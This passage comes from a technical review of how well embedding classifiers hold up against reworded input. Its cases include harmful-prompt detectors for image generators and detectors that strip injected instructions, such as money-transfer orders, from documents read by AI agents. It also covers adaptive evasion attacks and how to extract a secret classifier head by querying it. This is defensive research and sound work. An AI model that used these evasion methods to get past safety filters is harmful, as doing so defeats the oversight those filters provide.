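Punjabi tested the effect of wording by ranking each original prompt's score among those of its paraphrases. If a prompt has nine paraphrases and wording has no systematic effect on the score, the original is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, and a rule that flags it only when it scores highest will raise a false alarm at most 10% of the time. The originals' ranks were clearly uneven for all five classifiers, so rewording shifted the scores systematically. The cause could be a consistent pattern in how the paraphrasing program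 rewrites prompts, or a weakness of the classifiers.

Punjabi then used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. This lowered the false alarm rate to 11–23%, but the share of harmful requests detected on another benchmark fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14%, so they flagged harmful requests hardly more often than harmless ones.

The method may partly explain this poor result. If the threshold for a harmful request comes from paraphrases of that request, the paraphrases are harmful too. A classifier that responded only to meaning would give them all similar scores, so the original would not stand out. The false alarms at the default settings are a more useful finding. They show that a detector needs testing on reworded harmless text as well as reworded attacks, since any training that makes it more likely to flag text could increase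 false alarms.

### What evasion costs the attacker

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) tests an embedding detector against an attacker who knows everything about it. The detector screens prompts for image generators. A fixed encoder places each prompt in a curved space, and training sets a single number, a radius R, using only harmless prompts. The detector flags any prompt further than R from the centre. On ordinary prompts, it caught 98% of the harmful ones, and 98% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

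The attacker starts with a harmful target prompt t and searches for a rewrite c that maximises

cos(c, t) − λ · max(0, d(c) − R)

where cos(c, t) is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and d(c) is the distance of the rewrite from the centre. The first term rewards staying close to the target and the second penalises being detected. A larger λ makes evasion more important. The detector caught 99% of the rewrites at λ = 0, 80% at 0.3, 35% at 0.5 and 12% at 1.

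Maljkovic and colleagues note that the rewrites at high λ had lost much of their harmful content, and that the images generated from them were also less harmful. They conclude that the detector works as long as a prompt keeps its harmful intent. The result is encouraging, but the test is circular in the way described earlier, because the attack measures meaning with the detector's own encoder. The search passes over any rewrite that a person would recognise as harmful but that the encoder places far from the target, so the experiment probably overstates how much harmful content a prompt must lose to evade the detector.

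*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found the same trade-off in a broader comparison that used more than one detector. It used 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Filters caught most jailbreaks, and the more advanced ones that got through were less effective at producing harmful answers. An attacker has to get past both the filter and the language model, and wording that gets past one can work less well on the other. A spammer only has to get past the filter and keep the offer understandable to the reader.

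### Training the head on shifts and paraphrases

Training a classifier on reworded examples is the obvious way to make it less sensitive to rewording. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) did this with a fixed encoder in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, so their study applies directly to embedding classifiers. Their detector is meant to protect AI agents, which read web pages, emails and other documents while carrying out a user's request. An attacker can hide an instruction in such a document, for example to send money to the attacker's account. The detector deletes any sentence it classifies as malicious before the agent reads the document.

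Judging sentences separately stops harmless text from diluting a malicious sentence, but it normally loses the context. Liu and colleagues restore the context with a second embedding. If φ is the encoder, q the user's request, s the document and s₋ⱼ the document without sentence j, the head receives

φ(sentence j) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s₋ⱼ)

The second part measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of everything else. "Transfer 500 dollars" should change it less when the user asked to pay a bill than when the user asked for a news summary. Each part has 1,024 numbers, and the head is a small neural network that takes all 2,048 as input. The method is called context-aware detection, or CAD.

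They first trained the head on 24,665 ordinary and malicious sentences, then continued training with the objective

min over θ of α · L(rewritten attacks) + (1 − α) · L(original data)

where θ is the head's weights, L its error and α the weight given to rewritten attacks. They made the rewritten attacks in two ways.

The first changes the finished embedding directly, without changing any text. It shifts each coordinate by at most ε, in whichever direction makes the head's error larger, where ε is 25% of the average size of a coordinate. In the three-number example from the first section, the spam message had the embedding (0.9, 0.2, −0.4), and the head's weights were (3, −1, −2). The average size of a coordinate is 0.5, so ε is 0.125. The worst shift changes the embedding to (0.775, 0.325, −0.275) and lowers the score from 2.3 to 1.55. In general, the worst shift lowers a linear head's score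 by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such shifts therefore discourages the head from giving weight to coordinates that contribute little, which is also the purpose of a learned mask.

The second way uses real text that a language model produced by rewriting each malicious instruction up to three times in each of seven styles. The encoder processed these paraphrases as usual. Liu and colleagues did not select the paraphrases for how well they fooled the detector, so the paraphrases are much weaker than an adaptive attack. They are more realistic than the shifts, however, which may not correspond to any possible sentence.

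### What the training gained and what it cost

To test the detector, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt against the defended agent as feedback. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The table shows the results on the AgentDojo benchmark before any training on rewrites. PromptGuard 2, DataFilter and PIGuard are other filters that inspect the text before the agent uses it.

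| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, fixed test | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

PIGuard and CAD both stopped every attack in the fixed test, so they seemed equally secure, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD. CAD lowered the agent's task completion rate by about eight percentage points, because the detector sometimes deleted sentences that the agent needed.

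The next table shows how further training changed results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. "Tasks" is the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, and "attacks" is the success rate of the adaptive attack.

| Training | α | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDyn, tasks | AgentDyn, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 0.001 | 58.3% | 7.6% | 27.3% | 10.7% |
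| Paraphrases | 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| Shifts | 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifts | 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Increasing α from 0.001 to 0.01 roughly halved the success of attacks on AgentDojo and lowered task completion by eight or nine points. On AgentDyn, attack success fell by more than a third and task completion by only two or three points. At α = 0.05, hardly any attacks succeeded, but the detector deleted nearly everything on AgentDyn, so the agent could do almost nothing there.

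The rows in the second table are averages over several training runs, so they are safer to compare with one another than with CAD before the extra training. CAD completed 36.7% of the AgentDyn tasks before that training. Compared with this figure, even the lightest training seems to greatly reduce the share of completed tasks, but the 36.7% may have been luck. Raising CAD's decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should make it delete fewer sentences and leave the agent more useful, yet the share of completed tasks fell to 23.3%. The scores move in steps that imply only about 60 tasks, so differences of this size can easily be noise.

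Lowering the detector's decision threshold is a simpler way to catch more attacks, so it is a useful control for training on rewrites. On AgentDojo, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 only reduced attack success from 8.0% to 7.3%. Training on rewrites reduced it further, so it did more than make the detector stricter on all inputs.

The most surprising result is that artificial shifts worked almost as well as real paraphrases. Their size and direction may explain this. If an embedding's coordinates roughly follow a bell curve, moving each one by a quarter of their average size moves the whole vector by about a fifth of its length. That is about as far as one synonym moved it in measurements by Mahajan and colleagues, and less than half as far as a typical paraphrase does. But the shift goes entirely in the direction that most harms the head's performance, while a paraphrase moves the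 embedding in many directions that make no difference, so a fairly small worst-case shift can substitute for a much larger ordinary one.

This is useful for anyone with a fixed encoder, since shifting vectors takes little compute and needs no language model. The evidence is still limited to six rounds of rewriting by an attacker who saw only what the agent did. Someone who downloaded the same public encoder and trained a similar head could search for much longer. Liu and colleagues also note that the method can't remove an instruction from a useful sentence without losing the whole sentence. The best α varied by task. Training helped the banking agent with almost no downside, but it gave an agent working with GitHub little security and had a large downside.

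### Training the encoder

If synonyms move an embedding too far, one can also retrain the encoder so that they move it less. Rafiei Asl, Blanco and Takabi (2023), in *RobustEmbed*, used contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes the others apart. For a text with embedding z, a matching embedding z⁺ and the embeddings zₖ of other texts, the basic quantity to minimise is

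−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ)) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and τ controls how much the closest texts count. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches zero, when z is much more similar to its match than to anything else. RobustEmbed adds a second match. It makes a worst-case change to the vectors of the input tokens, as FreeLB does, and trains the encoder to place the altered text next to the original.

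When the encoders were fine-tuned on seven tasks, TextFooler succeeded about half as often with the new encoder as with SimCSE, almost the same result as for the similar encoder in *RobustSentEmbed*. BAE succeeded on 34.8% of texts with the new encoder and 70.2% with SimCSE. With the encoders fixed and a logistic regression on top, accuracy on unattacked text averaged 86.2% across six classification tasks for the new encoder and 85.7% for SimCSE. Rafiei Asl and colleagues ran the attacks only on the fine-tuned classifiers and the similarity tasks, so they did not measure the gain in robustness for a fixed encoder with a small classifier on top.

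The RobustEmbed paper argues that an attacker can't turn its training method into an attack, because the method alters vectors and an attacker has to write words. But an attacker can approximate a change to the vectors quite closely with words. The method of Meng and colleagues computes the direction in which the embedding would have to move for the attack to succeed, tries real substitutes for a word, and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest in that direction. Using this method against RobustEmbed would be a stricter test than TextFooler, which isn't tailored to the defence.

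Meng and colleagues also used their word-level attack for training. They could apply it during contrastive training, before the classifier had seen any labels, or while fine-tuning BERT on the labelled task. The table compares the results on news topics. The distances are between the embeddings of 1,000 news items and those of rewrites that had fooled ordinary BERT.

| Training on rewrites | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success | Distance to the rewrite |
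|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 87.6% | 2.4 |
| In contrastive training | 94.3% | 80.7% | 1.8 |
| In fine-tuning | 94.4% | 25.1% | 0.7 |
| In both | 94.4% | 23.5% | 0.7 |

Almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning with labels. The distance between different news items stayed at about 4 throughout, so the encoder had not simply moved all texts closer together. The gain was much smaller on long film reviews, where fine-tuning on rewrites only reduced TextFooler's success rate from 99% to 75%.

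Clean accuracy barely changed, but the training may have drawbacks that clean accuracy doesn't measure. According to the human ratings described earlier, most "synonyms" in such attacks change the meaning, and this training teaches the classifier to give the same answer anyway. It could learn to overlook a word that matters. Testing on pairs of sentences that differ in one important word might reveal this problem, which a test set of ordinary news items would not.

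### Protection against one kind of rewrite

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) study whether training on one kind of rewrite helps against another. They trained three kinds of model that score texts. The closest to an embedding classifier is a search model, which uses a BERT encoder and ranks passages by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to a query's. One attack swapped words in an irrelevant passage for replacements suggested by a language model until the passage ranked first. With up to 512 steps and no requirement to preserve the meaning, it always succeeded, so the useful measure is how many edits it needed. Another attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the passage's score went up.

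| Search model trained on | Edits needed, word swaps | Success, inserted sentence | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 33.9 | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Typos and shuffled words | 38.5 | 29.5% | 57.4 |
| Worst-case shifts of token vectors | 36.2 | 28.2% | 58.1 |
| Inserted sentences | 33.9 | 10.2% | 57.0 |
| Paraphrases | 34.1 | 29.6% | 57.3 |
| All except paraphrases | 44.0 | 10.4% | 57.7 |

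("All except paraphrases" also includes word swaps chosen with the model's gradient.)

Training on inserted sentences cut the success of insertion attacks by two thirds but did nothing against word swaps. The other methods made word swaps slightly harder and hardly affected insertions. The results varied somewhat by model. In models that score chatbot answers, training on insertions also raised the number of word swaps needed for a successful attack from 49 to 74. Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, and search quality did not fall. Liu and colleagues' study, in contrast, found a large drop in performance, perhaps because a ranking model has no threshold at which it starts deleting useful text.

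Training on paraphrases barely helped in Tamber and colleagues' tests but worked well in Liu and colleagues'. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues tested on rewritten instructions, which resemble paraphrases, while Tamber and colleagues tested on word swaps and insertions. Training spam filters on altered text messages likewise protected them mainly against similar alterations. A defender therefore has to guess which changes attackers will make or train on many kinds of rewrite.

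For insertions, an embedding classifier may not be able to copy Tamber and colleagues' method. They added a penalty whenever an inserted sentence raised a passage's score. The equivalent for a spam filter would penalise any harmless addition x that lowers the score of a spam message m:

max(0, s(m) − s(m + x))²

Tamber and colleagues could reduce their penalty by changing the encoder. Training a linear head on a fixed encoder can do little to reduce it, because enough harmless text will dilute the spam whatever weights the head has learned. A defender who keeps the encoder fixed would do better to score sentences separately, as Liu and colleagues did, and train on rewrites to handle synonyms and paraphrases.

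## What a mask can change mathematically

Training on rewrites changes how much weight the head gives to each coordinate of the embedding. A fixed coordinate mask is a cruder way to do this, since it only sets some of the weights to zero. It can't give the head any ability that training without a mask couldn't. It may still lead to better weights if it removes coordinates that rewriting changes a lot and that carry little information about the class. Keeping the mask secret adds little protection when the attacker has the encoder and sees exact scores, because 769 queries are then enough to reconstruct a masked linear head. The derivations and worked examples below start from the definitions, except where the text names a published paper as the source.

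### Absorbing the mask into the head

A masked linear head computes w·(m ⊙ e) + b. The first part is the sum of wᵢmᵢeᵢ over all coordinates, and it makes no difference whether mᵢ multiplies eᵢ or wᵢ first. So

w·(m ⊙ e) + b = (m ⊙ w)·e + b

The right-hand side is an unmasked head with weights m ⊙ w. In the three-number example, the head (3, −1, −2) with the mask (1, 1, 0) gives every text the same score as an unmasked head with weights (3, −1, 0).

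The same argument applies to a neural head. Its first layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights with one column per coordinate, and masking a coordinate has the same effect as setting its column to zero. In a random forest, a masked coordinate is zero for every text, so any branching rule that uses it sends every text down the same branch and can be deleted.

Engineers already use this fact. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users run a public encoder themselves and an encrypted server runs a small private head. The head includes learned weights between 0 and 1 that scale groups of coordinates, much like a soft mask. After training, these weights are multiplied into the head's first layer, so they require no extra encrypted computation. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) makes the same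 point about services that rescale their inputs.

A linear head on masked embeddings is equivalent to a single linear head on the original embedding e only if the mask is the same for every text. A new mask for each query produces a different head each time. Rescaling the masked embedding to length 1 before scoring also breaks this equivalence, because the score is then no longer linear in e.

Training could have produced the masked head without a mask, but it wouldn't necessarily have done so. Wei and colleagues added their weights because coordinates with large values can dominate training even when they are not the most useful. Any gain from a mask therefore comes from which head it selects, so a fair test compares it with other ways of selecting a head, such as penalising large weights or training on rewrites.

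### Distance to the decision boundary

One measure of robustness is how far an embedding has to move before the classifier changes its answer. Moving it a distance t directly against the weights m ⊙ w lowers the score by t‖m ⊙ w‖, and no other direction lowers it faster. The distance to the boundary, where the score is zero, is therefore

|s| / ‖m ⊙ w‖

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives the nearest point on the boundary, which is e − s·v/‖v‖² for v = m ⊙ w.

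A mask changes both parts of the fraction. It removes the masked coordinates' contribution to the score, and it shortens the weight vector, which makes the score less sensitive to shifts. In the three-number example, the distance falls from 2.3/3.74 = 0.61 without a mask to 1.5/3.16 = 0.47 with the mask (1, 1, 0), so this mask makes it easier to get the message past the filter.

Now suppose that four coordinates carry equal evidence. A spam message has the embedding (1, 1, 1, 1), a legitimate one has (0, 0, 0, 0), the weights are (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = −2. If we mask two coordinates and change b to −1, the boundary stays halfway between the two messages. Both heads classify both messages correctly, but the spam is closer to the masked head's boundary than to the original head's.

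A mask does better when the head gives a large weight to a useless coordinate. Suppose a fifth coordinate is 0 for both messages and has a weight of 3. It doesn't change either score, but an attacker who can lower it by 0.67 gets the spam through without changing anything else.

| Head | Score of the spam | Length of the weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal coordinates | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
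| Two of the four masked, b = −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Four equal coordinates and a fifth with weight 3 | 2 | 3.61 | 0.55 |
| The fifth masked | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a mask removes a single coordinate and leaves the bias b unchanged. If a is the coordinate's share of the score and q is its share of the squared length of the weights, the mask multiplies the distance to the decision boundary by (1 − a)/√(1 − q). When q is small, the distance increases only if a is less than about half of q.

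With four equal coordinates, the mask doesn't even stop an attacker who doesn't know about it. The best shift of length 1 against the unmasked head lowers every coordinate by 0.5. This brings the unmasked score to 2 − 2 = 0 and the masked score to 1 − 1 = 0, so neither head still blocks the message. The same happens with any number of equal coordinates. If the mask keeps a share k of them, the masked score and the effect of this shift on it both shrink by the factor k, so a shift that brings one score to 0 also brings the other to 0. The masked head's own boundary is closer, at √k times the distance to the unmasked head's boundary, or 0.32 times if the mask keeps a tenth of the coordinates.

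Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this loss. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found that removing a random half of an embedding's coordinates did little harm to classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two large encoders classified almost as well with 8 coordinates, 0.2% of the original number, while an encoder called E5-large lost about 13 points when cut to 128 coordinates. The first two results show that embeddings contain a lot of redundancy, but a mask that removes it could still weaken the defence, because an attacker may have to work harder when the same evidence appears in many places.

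### What a penalty on weights already does

Ordinary training would probably have given the fifth coordinate a weight of zero without a mask. Most software for SVMs and logistic regression penalizes large weights. If the coordinate is zero in every training message, its weight does nothing to reduce errors, so the penalty pulls the weight to zero. If a mask improves on a head with a weight of 3 on that coordinate, it is only correcting for poor training.

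Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the connection between penalties and robustness is exact for SVMs. Under mild conditions, an SVM that minimises

c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·eᵢ + b))

where yᵢ is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, ends up with the same head as one trained against worst-case shifts of the training embeddings whose lengths add up to at most c. In this sense a standard SVM already trains against an attacker who can move embeddings directly.

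Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that the right penalty on a linear classifier's weights depends on what the attacker can do. Penalising the largest single weight, which spreads the weights evenly, is best against an attacker who changes a few coordinates a lot. If the attacker instead changes every coordinate a little, the best penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, as a mask would.

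Demontis and colleagues tested several penalties on a spam filter that checked for 200 words. Their attacker changed a few words per email, and the SVM with the most evenly spread weights held up best. This result counts against masking a word filter. In an embedding, however, one synonym can change all 768 numbers, so small shifts in every coordinate may be a better model of the attack. Under that model, the distance is |s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. It is 0.5 for the four equal coordinates with or without the mask, but for the head with the useless fifth coordinate, masking raises it from 0.29 to 0.5.

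The gain can be much larger if only a few coordinates carry any signal. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) proves that if the signal occupies K of N coordinates, a defence that exploits this reduces the effect of such shifts to about K/N of its original size, though the reduction is somewhat smaller if the attacker knows everything. With 77 of 768 coordinates, the effect would fall to about a tenth. But if classifiers work nearly as well on a random half of an embedding, its signal is probably not confined to a few coordinates.

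### Shifts that rewriting can cause

All these distances let the attacker move the embedding in any direction, which nobody can do by writing text. For a given message, let D be the set of shifts e′ − e that permitted rewrites can produce. A masked head blocks every one of those rewrites if

s + min over δ in D of (m ⊙ w)·δ > 0

where the minimum picks out the rewrite that lowers the score most. A boundary may be very close to the embedding without doing any harm, if no rewrite leads there.

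This can reverse the conclusion about masking two of the four equal coordinates. Suppose rewriting can simultaneously lower each of the two unmasked coordinates by at most 0.1 and each of the two masked ones by at most x.

| x | Worst score without the mask | Worst score with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the masked head catches a message that the unmasked head would let through. The two masked coordinates add 1 to the score (2 from the embedding, less the change in b), and rewriting can subtract 2x, so the mask helps in the worst case when x is above 0.5. More generally, a mask helps when the masked coordinates change a lot under rewriting and carry little information about the class. DeepCloak, a defence for image classifiers, uses the same idea.

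It isn't clear that text embeddings have many such coordinates. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that automatic paraphrasing shifted a detector's embeddings in a consistent direction. But the researchers had trained that detector to distinguish several levels of paraphrasing, which may have created the direction. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), heads trained on rewritten student posts and tested on the originals lost little accuracy when the encoder was built to capture meaning. If ordinary rewriting hardly affects the directions a head uses, a mask has little to remove.

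At the other extreme, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty" direction in the internal activations of several language models. This direction separated two classes almost perfectly on the original questions (an AUC of at least 0.9997), but the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, even when the paraphrases only replaced words. No mask could protect a classifier head that depended on such a direction alone, because the coordinates that change under paraphrasing are also the ones that carry the information.

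The way a builder chooses the mask matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of selecting between 100 and 400 words for a spam filter from a list of 500. The usual way maximises accuracy. Theirs chooses a list of zeros and ones, θ, to maximise

G(θ) + λ·S(θ)

where G is accuracy, S is the average number of word changes that spam needs to get through, and λ sets the balance. The two filters were about equally accurate on unaltered email, but the filter that took the attacker into account caught significantly more of the altered spam. It was still far from secure. An attacker who knew the selected words, and had trained a substitute filter on just 500 emails, could get past it almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

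Selecting features without considering the attacker can make a classifier less robust. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), some networks became easier to fool when trained on fewer features, because each remaining feature counted for more. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that two methods of ranking features by usefulness improved robustness fairly consistently, while the effect of other methods varied with the classifier and the attack. These studies used features that an attacker changes more or less directly. To apply Zhang and colleagues' method to embeddings, a builder would have to estimate S by rewriting texts, which takes much longer.

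### Masks and projections

A mask removes whole coordinates, but rewriting a message doesn't have to move its embedding along a coordinate axis. Suppose spam has the embedding (1, −1), legitimate mail has (−1, 1), and rewriting can add any amount t to both numbers. A head that uses only the first coordinate gives the spam a score of 1 + t, which a rewrite with t = −1 lowers to zero. If the mask keeps only the second coordinate, a rewrite with t = 1 does the same. But a head with the weights (1, −1) gives the spam a score of (1 + t) − (−1 + t) = 2 for any t.

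A builder can achieve the same by removing the direction (1, 1) before the head sees the embedding. This is called a projection. For a direction u of length 1, it replaces e with e − (u·e)u, as Ren and colleagues did with the mean direction. A linear head absorbs a projection just as it absorbs a mask:

w·(e − (u·e)u) = (w − (u·w)u)·e

A mask of zeros and ones is a projection that removes only coordinate axes. Other projections can remove any direction, which makes them more flexible. A builder could choose the directions to remove by collecting the embedding shifts from many rewrites and finding where they are largest, but some of those directions may also separate the classes. A linear head trained on enough rewrites could learn to balance resistance to these shifts against class separation without a mask or projection.

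Some evidence from models that embed both images and text supports choosing carefully which directions to remove. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) found that removing certain "noise" directions left accuracy unchanged, while removing the same number of random directions usually lowered it. The test used unaltered images, so it doesn't show any gain in robustness.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that deleting the few coordinates with unusually large values inside a model considerably reduces its performance on downstream tasks. Masking such coordinates in the finished embedding might reduce performance less if the classifier head is retrained, since no further model layers depend on the missing values.

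### How many queries reveal a secret mask

Suppose the attacker has the public encoder, doesn't know the head or the mask, and sees the exact score of every text they submit. The unknowns are the 768 numbers in m ⊙ w and the constant b. Each text gives one equation,

(m ⊙ w)·e + b = s

in which the attacker knows e and s. So 769 texts determine everything, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. If the filter returns a probability p instead of a score, the attacker first converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)). Varied texts should normally give independent equations. If the embeddings of all possible texts leave some directions unused, the attacker can't learn the weights in those directions, but no text's score depends on them either.

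The number of possible masks of zeros and ones, 2⁷⁶⁸, gives no protection because the attacker doesn't have to guess the mask. Solving the equations gives m ⊙ w directly. The original weights of the masked coordinates remain unknown, but they have no effect on any score. The attacker can then use m ⊙ w to test unlimited drafts on their own computer. Recovering it takes 769 queries, fewer than TextFooler needed on average to attack a single long film review.

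Tramèr and colleagues used this method on logistic regressions with up to 112 inputs. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), copying a linear model typically takes one to four queries per parameter, which is at most about 3,100 here.

An attacker could recover the head even faster from some kinds of explanation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, notes that a single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that asking a model once for the nearest input it would classify differently can be enough to find the whole boundary. This fits the formula for the nearest point, since the line from e to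 that point is parallel to m ⊙ w. A spam filter has little reason to answer such queries.

### Rounding, labels and other heads

Rounding the probabilities helps the defender somewhat. A probability rounded to 0.50 fixes the score to within 0.02, but one rounded to 0.99 could correspond to any score between about 4.2 and 5.3. The attacker can compensate by choosing texts near the boundary or by sending more of them. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of classifiers with several classes to four or five decimals, the attack worked as well as before. With two or three decimals, it became less accurate but remained far better than an attack that used only labels.

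Returning only the label makes a bigger difference. Multiplying all the weights and b by the same positive number changes no labels, so labels can reveal only the boundary, which is all an attacker needs. For the same logistic regressions, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with a method by Lowd and Meek that searches for points on the boundary. Repeatedly training a copy and querying the points it was least sure about took 827 queries to reach 99% agreement. If the number of queries grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a head with 769 parameters would take roughly 38,000 queries with the first method or 16,000 with the second.

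Lowd and Meek's method also requires the attacker to feed chosen vectors to the head, which isn't possible if the attacker can submit only text. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, training a copy worked about as well when the attacker couldn't choose the vectors, but the inputs were simple categories, not sentences.

A few known labels can determine others with certainty. If a linear filter delivers several texts, it will also deliver any text whose embedding is a weighted average of theirs. Otto and colleagues show how to compute all the embeddings whose labels follow from those already known. With fewer than 769 texts, however, these embeddings fill no volume in a 768-dimensional space, so the label of almost any new draft remains uncertain. A spammer doesn't need certainty, because checking a good guess takes only one more query.

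Nonlinear heads take more work to copy. A neural head with 20 hidden units on a 768-number embedding has 15,401 parameters. Tramèr and colleagues copied a smaller network, with 2,225 parameters, almost perfectly using 11,125 queries that returned probabilities. With labels alone, they used an average of 108,200 queries per network and reached 99.2% agreement on test data. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that one step in recovering a network's exact parameters from labels can become exponentially harder as layers are added. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that random forests would also be harder to copy, but did not test any. In all these cases the difficulty comes from the head, and a mask only sets some of the head's weights to zero, which leaves the attacker with fewer unknowns.

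The *Gecko* experiments are consistent with this, even though the attacker's copies were much less accurate than the original. The attacker knew the public encoder but not the private weights, and made 6,400 queries to an image classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The best copy reached 85.7% accuracy, and a copy that reused the public encoder unchanged reached only 55.8%. The encoder produced 104,000 numbers per image, so 6,400 queries were far too few to solve for a linear head. This explains the poor accuracy of the copy that reused the encoder, regardless of the secret scaling.

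Limits on queries also slow the attacker down. If each account can submit 100 texts, the attacker needs eight accounts that share the same mask. Giving every user a different mask prevents this pooling, and replacing the mask regularly forces the attacker to start again. A learned mask is less suitable for either purpose because an attacker with similar data can repeat the selection. This is one reason to require that a secret transformation not depend on the data. Even a random mask protects only against attacks that require knowing the mask. When many coordinates carry the same evidence, a rewrite that fools an unmasked substitute classifier will often fool the masked head too, so the attacker may not need to query the real filter.

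## Experiments with learned masks

The best-known learned mask, DeepCloak, raised an image classifier's accuracy under attack from 30% to 42% by removing about five of its 256 features. But the test seems to have reused attacks made for the unmasked classifier, so it is weak evidence of how well the mask works against an attacker who knows it. On text, two methods that compress BERT's output resisted attacks aimed at them much better than ordinary BERT did. Both also retrained BERT, so their gains may not apply to a fixed encoder. There seems to be no published test of a learned mask on fixed sentence embeddings against an attacker who adapts to it.

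### DeepCloak

An image classifier usually computes a vector of features and passes it to a final linear layer, much as a text encoder passes an embedding to a head. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, put a mask between the two. They suspected that attackers exploit features the classifier doesn't need, and that these features change most under attack. So they made an attacked copy x′ of each training image x and added up the changes in each feature i:

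vᵢ = Σ |gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′)|

Here gᵢ(x) is the value of feature i for image x. The mask sets the features with the largest sums to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network needs no retraining.

The researchers made the attacked copies with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. They tried the mask on three networks that classify small photographs and one that recognises handwritten digits.

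| Network | Features masked | Clean accuracy, without and with mask | Accuracy under attack, without and with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 256 features | 1% | 94.3%, 93.7% | 29.6%, 39.2% |
| ResNet, 256 features | 2% | 94.3%, 91.3% | 29.6%, 42.3% |
| ResNet, 256 features | 6% | 94.3%, 90.2% | 29.6%, 41.7% |
| Wide ResNet, 640 features | 10% | 95.4%, 94.6% | 25.5%, 29.7% |
| VGG, 512 features | 10% | 93.6%, 93.4% | 23.6%, 26.3% |
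| Small network for digits, 200 features | 10% | 98.3%, 98.1% | 55.9%, 58.4% |

Most of the ResNet's gain came from masking the first two or three features. Masking beyond 2% of its features only lowered clean accuracy. Of the four networks, evidently only this one had a few unusually sensitive features. Masking 51 of VGG's 512 features, for example, gained less than three percentage points.

A weakness of the selection rule is that it ranks features only by how much they change under attack. Suppose feature A changes by 0.5 and differs by 4 between two classes, while feature B changes by 0.3 and differs by only 0.1. The rule removes A first, although A is far more useful for classification and its change is small compared with the difference between the classes. This may be why masking five features lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy by three points. With text embeddings, the rule might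 pick the few coordinates that are much larger than the rest. It would be better to rank features by their change divided by the difference between the classes.

Gao and colleagues also compared their mask with a random one of the same size, which is the right control for testing whether the choice of features matters. They published the result only as a graph, without giving the numbers or discussing them. A random 2% mask is easy to beat, because nine times out of ten it would miss all five of the most sensitive features. Beating it would show that those features are unusual, but not that the masked network can withstand a new attack.

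### Old attacks on a new classifier

Gao and colleagues write that they generated attacked versions of the test images and then "test all adversarial samples on each DNN model". This suggests that they used the unmasked network to make one set of attacked images, then ran that set through every masked version. If so, they tested the masked networks only against a transfer attack.

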